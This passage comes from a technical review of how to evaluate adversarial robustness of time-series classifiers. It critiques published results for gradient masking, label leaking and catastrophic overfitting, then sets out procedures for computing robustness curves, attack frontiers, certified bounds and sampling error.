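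Athalye and colleagues get around non-differentiable steps by running the real classifier forwards and replacing those steps with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For the share of positive responses, an S-shaped function could replace the jump at zero. For preprocessing that barely alters the series, such as rounding, the attack can treat the output as equal to the input. Using the approximation in the forward pass too made the attack much weaker or completely ineffective. For nearest-neighbour classifiers with time warping, *ReLATE+* cites work by Harford and colleagues, who attacked a distilled model, a network trained to imitate the classifier, and found the original highly vulnerable.

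When a defence is random, such as a model that adds fresh noise to each input, a single gradient reflects only one random draw. Athalye and colleagues therefore average the gradient over many draws at every step of the attack. The same averaging would be a natural way to test Han's ensemble of randomly altered copies.

The last common cause of a misleading curve is an attack with too few steps or the wrong step size. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking whether accuracy falls. Ma and Liang's heartbeat network would have failed this check, because it lost most of its protection between 20 steps and 100. Carlini and colleagues also suggest plotting the loss, which can still be rising when accuracy seems to have settled.

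### When the attack gives the answer away

Label leaking also raises accuracy, because the attack adds information about the correct class to the input and the network learns to use it.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes healthy from abnormal heartbeats in smooth recordings, and its weights alternate in sign from one time step to the next. If FGSM uses the true label, it adds a zigzag of +ε, −ε, +ε and so on to every healthy recording, and the opposite zigzag to every abnormal one. The original recordings contain almost none of this pattern, so a network trained on the perturbed ones can tell the classes apart by the direction of the zigzag and ignore the heartbeat.

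One symptom of label leaking is higher accuracy on attacked data than on clean data, since true robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The S4 model trained on PGD examples of handwritten digits showed this. Leaking probably affects FGSM more than iterative attacks, whose perturbations depend on the input in a more complicated way, but the S4 result suggests that it can affect iterative attacks too.

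Attacking with the network's own prediction instead of the true label prevents label leaking, because the perturbation then gives no information about the true label beyond that prediction. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked this way in 2019, so it can't explain their results.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong and colleagues (2020) named catastrophic overfitting, the collapse that leaves an FGSM-trained network accurate under FGSM but not under PGD. They found that FGSM training was more likely to fail when the attack started at the clean image or took too large a step. PGD accuracy then dropped to zero even on the training images, which distinguishes this failure from ordinary overfitting. As a partial remedy, they measured PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stopped training when that accuracy collapsed.

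Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli produced the same collapse with a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that moves the input toward the nearest decision boundary. They therefore describe the problem as overfitting to a weak attack rather than to the training data.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in unusual detail. Pan trained an image network on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, and saved its weights every 100 batches. In three runs, the collapse came between the 19th and 21st pass through the data. In one of them, two consecutive checkpoints looked like this:

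| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Over a whole pass, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, while accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%. Pan attributes the difference to saturated class scores, which create a flat region where short attacks stall but longer ones still find the boundary. The step size probably contributed, because three steps of 2/255 cover only 6/255 of the 8/255 budget. Someone who added this three-step attack to an FGSM test would have measured high accuracy under both and wrongly concluded that the model was robust.

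Pan also investigated why training doesn't restore the lost robustness. Moving the weights in a straight line from a robust average of recent weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD. Minimizing the loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back. This is good evidence of how weakly the training loss reflects robustness in one kind of network, but it doesn't explain why the weights start to drift.

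*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an explanation closer to label leaking. It compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a certain answer whenever a trigger pattern appears. In this comparison, the FGSM perturbation is the trigger. After FGSM training, predictions for attacked images of the same class were much more alike than after PGD training. But the FGSM perturbations within a class were less alike than PGD's, which one would not expect if each class had one fixed trigger.

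*SORA* groups the proposed remedies into those that add random noise before the FGSM step, those that penalise abnormal adversarial examples, and those that adapt the step size during training. Pan instead resets the weights to their running average when PGD accuracy on held-out images drops. On CIFAR-10, this prevented collapse in every run of a modified training method that otherwise failed half the time. It did not work for plain FGSM training, because the running average drifts there too.

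A complete FGSM curve can sometimes reveal the problem without PGD. Small FGSM steps can still fool a collapsed network, so its accuracy may fall and then rise again as the perturbation budget approaches the training budget. This is the first warning sign in the table. A single FGSM measurement at the training budget would not show this pattern.

### Do FGSM-trained time-series models resist BIM?

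Rathore, Basak and colleagues (2021), in *Untargeted, Targeted and Universal Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Time Series*, report that they do. They used ResNets that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had trained, on the 54 UCR datasets with more than two classes. They created one FGSM example for each training series, with a budget of 0.1, and trained the networks for another 1,500 passes on the original and perturbed series together. The averages in the first row below are calculated from their results for each dataset.

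| Dataset | Original network, clean | Original network, BIM | Retrained network, FGSM series | Retrained network, BIM series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 54 | 80.2% | 16.0% | 70.8% | 55.6% |
| ECG5000 | 93.5% | 32.0% | 92.1% | 88.0% |
| Adiac | 83.1% | 0.5% | 67.0% | 14.1% |
| OliveOil | 86.7% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 30.0% |
| Meat | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 6.7% |

Retraining greatly improves average accuracy, but protection against FGSM doesn't always extend to BIM. On the Meat dataset, the retrained network classified series perturbed with FGSM as well as the original network had classified clean ones, but it misclassified nearly all the series perturbed with BIM.

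Even the good results probably don't measure robustness to BIM. Rathore and colleagues write that they generated the adversarial samples from the original network in all the relevant experiments, and they describe testing samples on both the original and the retrained network. If these samples include the test series in the table, BIM never used the retrained network's gradients. The last column would then show how well perturbations transfer from the original network to the retrained one, and accuracy under a direct attack could be far lower.

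Some of the results also show the symptom of label leaking. On 13 of the 54 datasets, the retrained network was more accurate on FGSM series than the original network was on clean ones. On DistalPhalanxOutlineAgeGroup, a set of finger-bone outlines, the original network was 79.8% accurate on clean series, and the retrained network was 93.5% accurate on BIM series. The attack used the true labels, so the retrained network may have learned to infer them from the perturbations. The additional training may also have improved the network in general, which seems likely on DiatomSizeReduction, where the original network was badly overfitted. The paper doesn't report the retrained networks' clean accuracy, which would help distinguish these explanations.

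Results on image models don't settle how the retrained networks would perform under direct attack. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that FGSM training from scratch left models with almost no accuracy under PGD. FGSM fine-tuning of a pretrained transformer stayed stable at moderate budgets, up to about 16/255 when training small added modules and about 24/255 when training only the bias terms. Rathore and colleagues also started from trained networks, but they never recomputed the perturbations, so training did not include attacks on the networks' updated weights. The 2021 claim therefore remains untested. Running BIM and PGD on the retrained networks would test it.

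### Curves that rise and attacks that lose to simpler ones

Rathore and colleagues also plotted accuracy against ε for undefended networks. On the Car dataset, accuracy under both FGSM and BIM fell to a minimum and then rose slightly or levelled off. Most other datasets showed similar trends. They suggest that very large perturbations distort the series so much that the network predicts a random class.

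If measured accuracy rises with the perturbation budget, the rise may reflect how the attack behaves, since the true curve can't rise. For FGSM, the likely explanation is overshooting. For BIM, the cause may be the step size. Rathore and colleagues took ten steps of half the budget, so each value could only move by −ε, −ε/2, 0, ε/2 or ε. At a large ε, this grid may be too coarse to reach inputs that the network misclassifies.

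Their results on Trace, a set of simulated sensor readings from a nuclear plant, show another warning sign at the ordinary budget of 0.1. BIM reduced accuracy to 52%, while a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every series, reduced it to 34%. BIM could use a different perturbation for each series, so it must have missed successful perturbations for at least 18% of them.

Galib and Bashyal (2023) conclude in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models through Adversarial Attack and Defense* that FGSM is a much stronger attack than BIM or PGD. They tested seven networks that predict from an EEG whether a person's eyes are open. FGSM lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 82% to 59%, PGD to 62% and BIM to 72%. FGSM lowered accuracy more than BIM on all seven networks and more than PGD on five.

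Unequal budgets may explain why BIM does badly in Galib and Bashyal's experiments. They tuned ε between 0.1 and 0.3, and the step size between 0.1 and 0.2, separately for each attack and model. They don't list the values they chose, so FGSM may have had up to three times the budget of the attacks it beat. They suggest instead that BIM does badly because it starts at the original input, but this is less plausible because FGSM starts there too.

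The forecasting experiments fit this explanation. If a model is nearly linear, BIM and FGSM should cause the same error at the same budget, and tripling the budget should roughly triple the error. For temperature and wind speed, the two attacks caused errors identical to two decimal places in all seven models. For power consumption, FGSM's errors were 2.4 to 3.1 times as large as BIM's. Budgets of 0.3 for FGSM and 0.1 for BIM would produce this pattern, though only the actual settings could confirm that they were used.

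The study's results on adversarial training need the same caution as those of Rathore and colleagues. Galib and Bashyal tested the retrained networks on the originally perturbed data, so the LSTM's recovery from 59% to 81% accuracy on FGSM series doesn't show how accurate it would be under a new FGSM attack computed from the retrained network's gradients.

The oddest result in *GENADA* is for the LSTM on PowerCons, where FGSM changed about 65 of the 180 predictions and the ten-step iterative attack changed only about 20. If both attacks had the same budget, the iterative attack must have missed many predictions it could have changed, but the paper gives only a range of budgets, so we can't tell whether they did.

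Something specific to the LSTM trained on PowerCons, such as saturated scores, is a more likely explanation for the result than gradients vanishing because of series length alone. The iterative attack changed most of the LSTM's predictions on GunPoint (150 steps) and Strawberry (235 steps), whose series are longer than those in PowerCons (144 steps).

The settings may have contributed, since the smallest step size that the paper allows leaves the attack no spare steps. The fooling rate could also favour FGSM, because it counts any changed prediction as a success. If a series is already misclassified, an attack that uses the true label pushes it further into the wrong class, so the prediction stays the same. An FGSM step that overshoots might instead move the series back to the correct class, which would count as a success. The paper calls the iterative attack on this LSTM a weak teacher for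 its generator but doesn't investigate why. Repeating the attack with more steps, and with the difference between the two scores as the loss, would test the first two explanations. Counting only correct predictions that become wrong would test the third.

In *ReLATE+*, the accuracies that rise with ε are not a sign of masking at all. The system first detects whether incoming series have been attacked, then identifies the type of attack, and finally selects a classifier that has resisted similar attacks. The rising figures belong to the first two stages:

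| Measurement, averaged over six datasets | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting BIM with a wavelet transform | 44.9% | 90.6% | 100.0% |
| Detecting FGSM with a wavelet transform | 44.0% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| Recognising the group of gradient-based attacks | 87.3% | 92.2% | 94.3% |

Larger perturbations leave clearer traces in the signal, so a detector should do better as the budget ε grows. These numbers measure the detector's performance, not the share of series that a classifier still labels correctly. The detector could score 94.3% at a budget of 0.2 even if the same attack fooled the classifier on every series.

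## How should a curve be computed, and how close is it to the truth?

Many of the misleading curves above came from attacks with too few steps, unsuitable step sizes or only one start. A careful procedure avoids most of these errors, but an attack can only prove that a series is vulnerable. To find out how far the measured curve might lie above the true one, a tester also needs certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation of a given size changes the prediction.

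### A procedure for a fixed set of budgets

The steps below estimate the robustness curve of a white-box classifier, with perturbations measured in the L-infinity norm. If the deployed system normalises its input, the attack should perturb the raw signal and treat the preprocessing as part of the model.

1. Classify the clean series. Give each misclassified series a flipping distance of 0 and don't attack it.
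2. Choose about ten budgets from the data. The lowest should be near the sensor's noise level, if anyone knows it, and the highest should be large enough to flip nearly every series. A trial run on 20 or 30 series will show where the curve falls, and most of the budgets belong there.
3. Start with the smallest budget, and set the step size to a fixed fraction of ε. Forty steps of ε/10 can move a value by 4ε in total, twice the width of the box.
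4. Run PGD from the original series and from several random starts. Use cross-entropy as the loss in some runs, and in others the lead of the correct class's score over the next-best score.
5. Check the prediction after every step. At the first error, record the largest change to any value, which may be smaller than ε.
6. Count a series as flipped if any run succeeded, both at this budget and at all larger ones, so that the curve can't rise. Attack only the survivors at the next budget.
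7. Attack the survivors again with twice as many steps, and with a method that needs no gradients. If accuracy falls noticeably, strengthen the attack and repeat.
8. For each ε, plot the share of all series whose recorded distance exceeds ε. Series that no attack flipped count as surviving at every budget tested.

A grid of budgets copied from another paper can skip the entire range over which accuracy falls. Ma and Liang's standard ECG network had lost half its accuracy at a budget of about 0.0023, so a grid that started at 0.01 would have shown the clean accuracy followed only by zeros.

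Combining the runs series by series in step 6 can matter as much as the number of runs. Suppose two attacks each flip 60 of 150 series. If they flip the same 60, combined accuracy is 60%, but if only 30 overlap, they flip 90 in total and accuracy is 40%. Reporting each attack separately would give 60% in both cases.

For 150 series, 10 budgets, 40 steps and 5 starts, the procedure needs at most 150 × 10 × 40 × 5 = 300,000 gradient evaluations, before the extra checks in step 7. An FGSM curve needs 150 evaluations. If all the series fit into one batch, the 300,000 evaluations take 2,000 forward-and-backward passes through the network. Skipping series that have already flipped avoids many of the evaluations. If the classifier starts with no errors and 15 series flip for the first time at each budget, the procedure needs between about 135,000 and 165,000 evaluations.

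### Finding the flipping distance directly

An attack can search for each series' flipping distance instead of testing fixed budgets, and these distances give the whole curve. Dong and colleagues did this in their benchmark of image classifiers. For attacks that work at a fixed budget, they ran a binary search on ε, trying a smaller budget when the attack succeeded and a larger one when it failed. Ten rounds narrow the search to about a thousandth of the starting range. With 40 steps and 5 starts per round, this again takes at most 300,000 gradient evaluations for 150 series, but it gives a much finer curve than ten fixed budgets.

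Binary search assumes that an attack that fails at one budget would also fail at all smaller ones, but FGSM can violate this. In the earlier example of overshooting, it flipped the series only at budgets between about 0.037 and 0.163. A search between 0 and 0.4 would start at 0.2, where the attack fails, and then look only at larger budgets. Checking a few small budgets first would avoid this mistake.

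Minimum-norm attacks adjust the budget while they run. Scionis and colleagues built one from Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. Their attack first estimates the distance to the decision boundary from the gradient. If the correct class leads by 0.4 and the gradient of that lead has an L1 norm of 4, the estimate is 0.4/4 = 0.1. When a step causes an error, the attack shrinks the budget towards the smallest successful perturbation so far. Otherwise, it expands it. Occasionally, it halves the step size and restarts from the best perturbation found.

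### The attack frontier

No single attack finds the smallest perturbation for every input. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis et al., July 2026) therefore uses the smallest perturbation that any attack in a large pool found for each input. The curve drawn from the sizes of these perturbations is the attack frontier, the lowest estimate of robust accuracy that the pool can give.

The Attack Optimality Index measures how close an attack's curve comes to the frontier. It uses a rectangle as high as the clean accuracy and as wide as the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The index is the area between the attack's curve and the top of the rectangle, divided by the same area for the frontier. A score of 100% means that the two curves coincide.

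An attack can score highly despite sizeable errors. The ten series used earlier to define the curve had a clean accuracy of 0.9, an area under the curve of 0.123 and a largest flipping distance of 0.40. The rectangle's area is therefore 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36, of which 0.237 lies above the frontier. For an attack that overestimates every distance by 10%, the area above the curve is 0.229, so the attack still scores 96.5%.

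Scionis and colleagues tested 20 models on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each model. They used 17 models to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation among the attacks, and the other 13 to test the resulting ensembles. They count each forward or backward pass as one query, so a gradient evaluation counts as two. The ensembles use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, compared with up to 4,000 per series for the grid procedure above. In the largest L-infinity ensemble, almost three-quarters of the queries went to random restarts.

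The comparison was with AutoAttack, which runs its four attacks at one budget: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with a loss based on differences between class scores, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and a random search that needs no gradients. With 12,000 queries, the ensembles did as follows on the 13 test models:

| Norm | Models where the ensemble's index matched or beat AutoAttack's | Models where it matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard budget | Average accuracy at the standard budget, relative to AutoAttack |
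|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L-infinity | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so in the L-infinity norm the ensemble and AutoAttack are about equally strong at the standard budget. Over the whole curve the ensemble has a small advantage, with an average index of 99.6% against 99.2%. Part of that advantage may come from how the two were compared. AutoAttack doesn't return distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where a curve's fall slows, these lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

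For robust models, the ensembles take less computation than AutoAttack to produce a whole curve. AutoAttack needs more queries when more images survive the attack, and in the L-infinity norm it used as many as 6,691 per image at a single budget. It needed only 192 on a model with no robust accuracy.

They then ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten budgets. In the L-infinity norm, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ranking. In the L2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five. To avoid choosing a budget, they propose a second index, which divides the area under a model's curve by the area under the defence frontier. For each image, this frontier uses the largest flipping distance among the models. Adding a model to the pool can therefore change the other models' scores.

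Scionis and colleagues report only one pair of models whose L-infinity curves cross beyond the standard budget, which is 4/255 on ImageNet. Under AutoAttack, the first model had 53.9% accuracy at that budget and the second had 45.2%, but the second was more accurate at larger budgets. The areas under the curves suggest there may be more such pairs. Under the ensemble, the first model is more accurate than a third at 4/255, by 54.1% to 51.3%, but the third has the larger area, with 79.5% of the defence frontier's area compared with 75.0% for the first. The third model must therefore be more accurate at some other budget, though the published figures don't show whether that budget is larger or smaller than 4/255.

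The experiments used no time-series data. The method needs only a distance for each input, so it should work on time series too, but the best mix of attacks may differ. The attacks keep inputs between 0 and 1, as pixel values require, so a tester would have to remove that limit for z-normalised series.

The frontier is also limited by its pool of attacks, all of which need gradients. If a model's gradients are masked and every attack fails on the same inputs, the frontier is too high, but each attack can still score close to 100%.

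### Bounds from above and below

An attack gives an upper bound on each flipping distance, and therefore on the robustness curve. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that certificates give lower bounds on both.

At any budget, attacks and verifiers may leave some series undecided. Suppose that at ε = 0.05 a classifier misclassifies 60 of 150 series, either unperturbed or under attack, and a verifier certifies 45 others as robust. The remaining 45 could be robust or vulnerable, so robust accuracy is between 30% and 60%. Stronger attacks can lower the upper bound, and better verifiers can raise the lower one.

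Closing the gap completely usually takes too much computation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that exact verification is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all networks. Verifiers either approximate or need much more computation.

Preprocessing also makes verification harder. Fink and colleagues tested the network at CERN with attacks instead of a verifier because normalising each window involves a variance, a square root and a division, all calculated from the altered signal. Verifiers typically need specially designed bounds for these operations. The measured 79.4% therefore has no certified lower bound.

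### Interval and linear bounds for sequence models

The simplest verifiers replace each input value x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε, then calculate an interval for each later value in the network. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, no perturbation within the input intervals can change the prediction.

These intervals are often much too wide. Suppose a network computes the same value twice and subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but if the value lies between −0.1 and 0.1, interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. A recurrent network feeds its hidden state back into itself at every time step, so this excess width can accumulate along the series.

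Linear bounds track these dependencies by enclosing each value between two linear functions of earlier values, then substituting backwards until only the inputs remain. In the subtraction example, the copies cancel and the result is exactly 0.

LSTMs are hard to certify because their gates multiply one curved function by another. In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) enclose each product between two planes. They fit a plane to sampled points, then shift it until it lies entirely on one side of the function. In their example of a single LSTM cell, the best-fitting planes showed only that the correct class's lead was at least −0.11, which doesn't rule out a misclassification. A tuned mixture of several planes raised the bound to 0.01 and certified the same prediction, so a failed certificate is not evidence that an adversarial example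 exists.

Ryou and colleagues also verified an LSTM that recognises spoken digits, including its sound preprocessing. The perturbations ranged from −90 to −70 decibels relative to the loudest value in the recording, or about 0.003% to 0.03% of that value. These budgets are far smaller than the 0.1 common in attacks on the UCR archive.

For recurrent networks, the gap between certificates and attacks can be very wide. *POPQORN* (2019) reports average L-infinity distances for ten networks that read handwritten digits as sequences. Attacks found average distances 13 to 35 times the certified ones. For one LSTM, the attack average was 0.255 and the certified average was 0.020, and the true average lies between them.

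*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) instead bounds how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. At a sequence length of 1, the bound was less than 1% above the largest sensitivity that a search found, but the gap compounded as the sequence grew.

Training can make a network easier to certify. At a budget of 0.03, with an adversary that could alter every step of the sequence, *RNN-Guard* (2023) reached 64.05% certified accuracy with a small recurrent network, compared with 9.04% for the next-best method. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) trained an LSTM to remember the first word of a sequence while an adversary could replace every word between the first and last. The LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy, but the sequences had at most ten words.

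### Randomised smoothing and the cost of changing norms

Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of a series, works with any architecture. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If p is a lower confidence limit on the share of copies that vote for the winning class, the prediction can't change within an L2 distance of

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used earlier. *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) uses this formula. With σ = 0.4 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.51. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, so an operator has to deploy the vote itself and accept the cost of many forward passes per prediction.

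Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, tested smoothing on six UCR datasets with 1,000 noisy copies per series, using a related formula that also gives L2 radii. An L2 radius r covers an L-infinity budget ε if the whole box of perturbations within that budget fits inside the L2 ball. For a series of T steps, the corners of the box are at an L2 distance of ε√T from its center, so the largest box that fits has ε = r/√T. A radius of 0.5 on a series of 144 steps therefore certifies an L-infinity budget of only 0.5/12, or about 0.042.

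The table applies this conversion to their results for a smoothed InceptionTime network with σ = 0.4:

| Dataset | Length | Accuracy | Average L2 radius | Converted to L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntheticControl | 60 | 99.7% | 0.902 | 0.116 |
| CBF | 128 | 100.0% | 0.979 | 0.087 |
| CricketX | 300 | 83.1% | 0.814 | 0.047 |
| ChlorineConcentration | 166 | 59.5% | 0.243 | 0.019 |

Only on SyntheticControl does the average radius cover the usual budget of 0.1.

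The conversion's error depends on the classifier. In the Gaussian example, the 100-step classifier's L2 distances are exactly √100 times its L-infinity distances, so the conversion is exact. For the classifier that uses only one of the 100 steps, the two distances are equal, so the conversion understates the L-infinity distance by a factor of ten.

The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 agree, p is only about 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, so the radius is at most about 2.5σ. On CBF, the average radii at noise levels of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 were 0.248, 0.494 and 0.979, almost exactly at this limit. The classifier may therefore be more robust than the certificates show, and more copies would probably raise the radii.

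The published average radii don't seem to count misclassified series as 0. On CricketX at σ = 0.1, accuracy was 82.3%, so counting errors as 0 would give an average of at most about 0.20, but the reported value is 0.230. The averages must either include the stability of wrong predictions or leave those series out, so they don't measure the area under a certified robustness curve. On ChlorineConcentration, raising σ from 0.1 to 1.6 increased the average radius from 0.144 to 3.228 while accuracy fell from 82.1% to 54.8%.

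Dong, Li and colleagues also attacked networks on ChlorineConcentration with PGD in the L2 norm. At a budget of 0.25, the attack succeeded on 98% of series for the unsmoothed network and 55% for the smoothed one. Averaging over several fixed masks, which set parts of the series to zero, lowered the success rate to about 25%. An L2 change of 0.25 spread evenly over 166 time steps changes each value by only 0.019.

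Two other kinds of certificate cover changes specific to time series. *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (2022) limits the mean of the noise in each channel instead of each value. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) gives the first certificates for dynamic time warping distance, but it covers anomaly detectors and leaves classification to future work. Its certified distance is zero for a window that varies too much within the few steps over which warping is allowed. One detector had a non-zero certificate for 51% of windows on satellite telemetry and 99.9% on credit-card data. On the credit-card data its F1 score was only 0.003, so the detector was useless even though nearly all of its predictions were provably stable.

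### Sampling error

Attacks and certificates bound the curve for the series in the test set. A different test set from the same source would give a different curve, and this error can go in either direction. If robust accuracy is A and there are n independent test series, the standard error is √(A(1 − A)/n). Near 50% it is largest:

| Test series | Standard error at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 (Beef) | 9.1 points |
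| 150 | 4.1 points |
| 390 (CricketX) | 2.5 points |
| 3,840 (ChlorineConcentration) | 0.8 points |

With 150 series, a measured accuracy of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 58%. The CERN network's 79.4% on 296 windows has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, or more if several windows come from the same scan and resemble each other.

These intervals apply to one budget at a time. Because the curve is one minus the cumulative distribution of the flipping distances, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band for all budgets at once. With 150 series, the band extends 11 points above and below the measured curve at 95% confidence. The band covers only sampling error, so the true curve can lie below it if the attack missed perturbations. It also excludes the variation between training runs, which a tester can measure only by training the network several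 times.

### Comparing two models

A comparison of two models should use the same test series, budgets and attack effort for both, with perturbations computed separately for each model. Using the same series makes the comparison more precise, because series that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose that at one budget model A gets 80 of 150 series right and model B gets 68, a difference of 8 percentage points. If the models were tested on different series, the standard error of the difference would be 5.8 points, and the lead could easily be chance. If they were tested on the same series, the standard error would depend on how many series only one of them got right. If A alone is right on 16 series and B alone on 4, the standard error is 2.9 points, and equally good models would split 20 disagreements at least this unevenly about 1.2% of the time. If those counts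 were 42 and 30, the lead would still be 8 points, but the standard error would be 5.6. Readers can't make this calculation when a paper reports only the two accuracies.

Researchers should choose the budget for such a test before looking at the curves. If they pick the budget where the gap is widest, they will see large differences between equally good models more often than calculated.

Even a clear difference between two curves may come from the attack instead of the models. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new model early if its curve from the 4,000-query ensemble is below an established model's curve from the 12,000-query ensemble. This is a sensible way to save computation, because more queries can only lower the new model's curve. But the established model's curve is also an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and a better attack might lower it. Proving that model A is more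 robust than model B on the test series at some budget requires a certified lower bound on A's accuracy that is higher than B's accuracy under attack.
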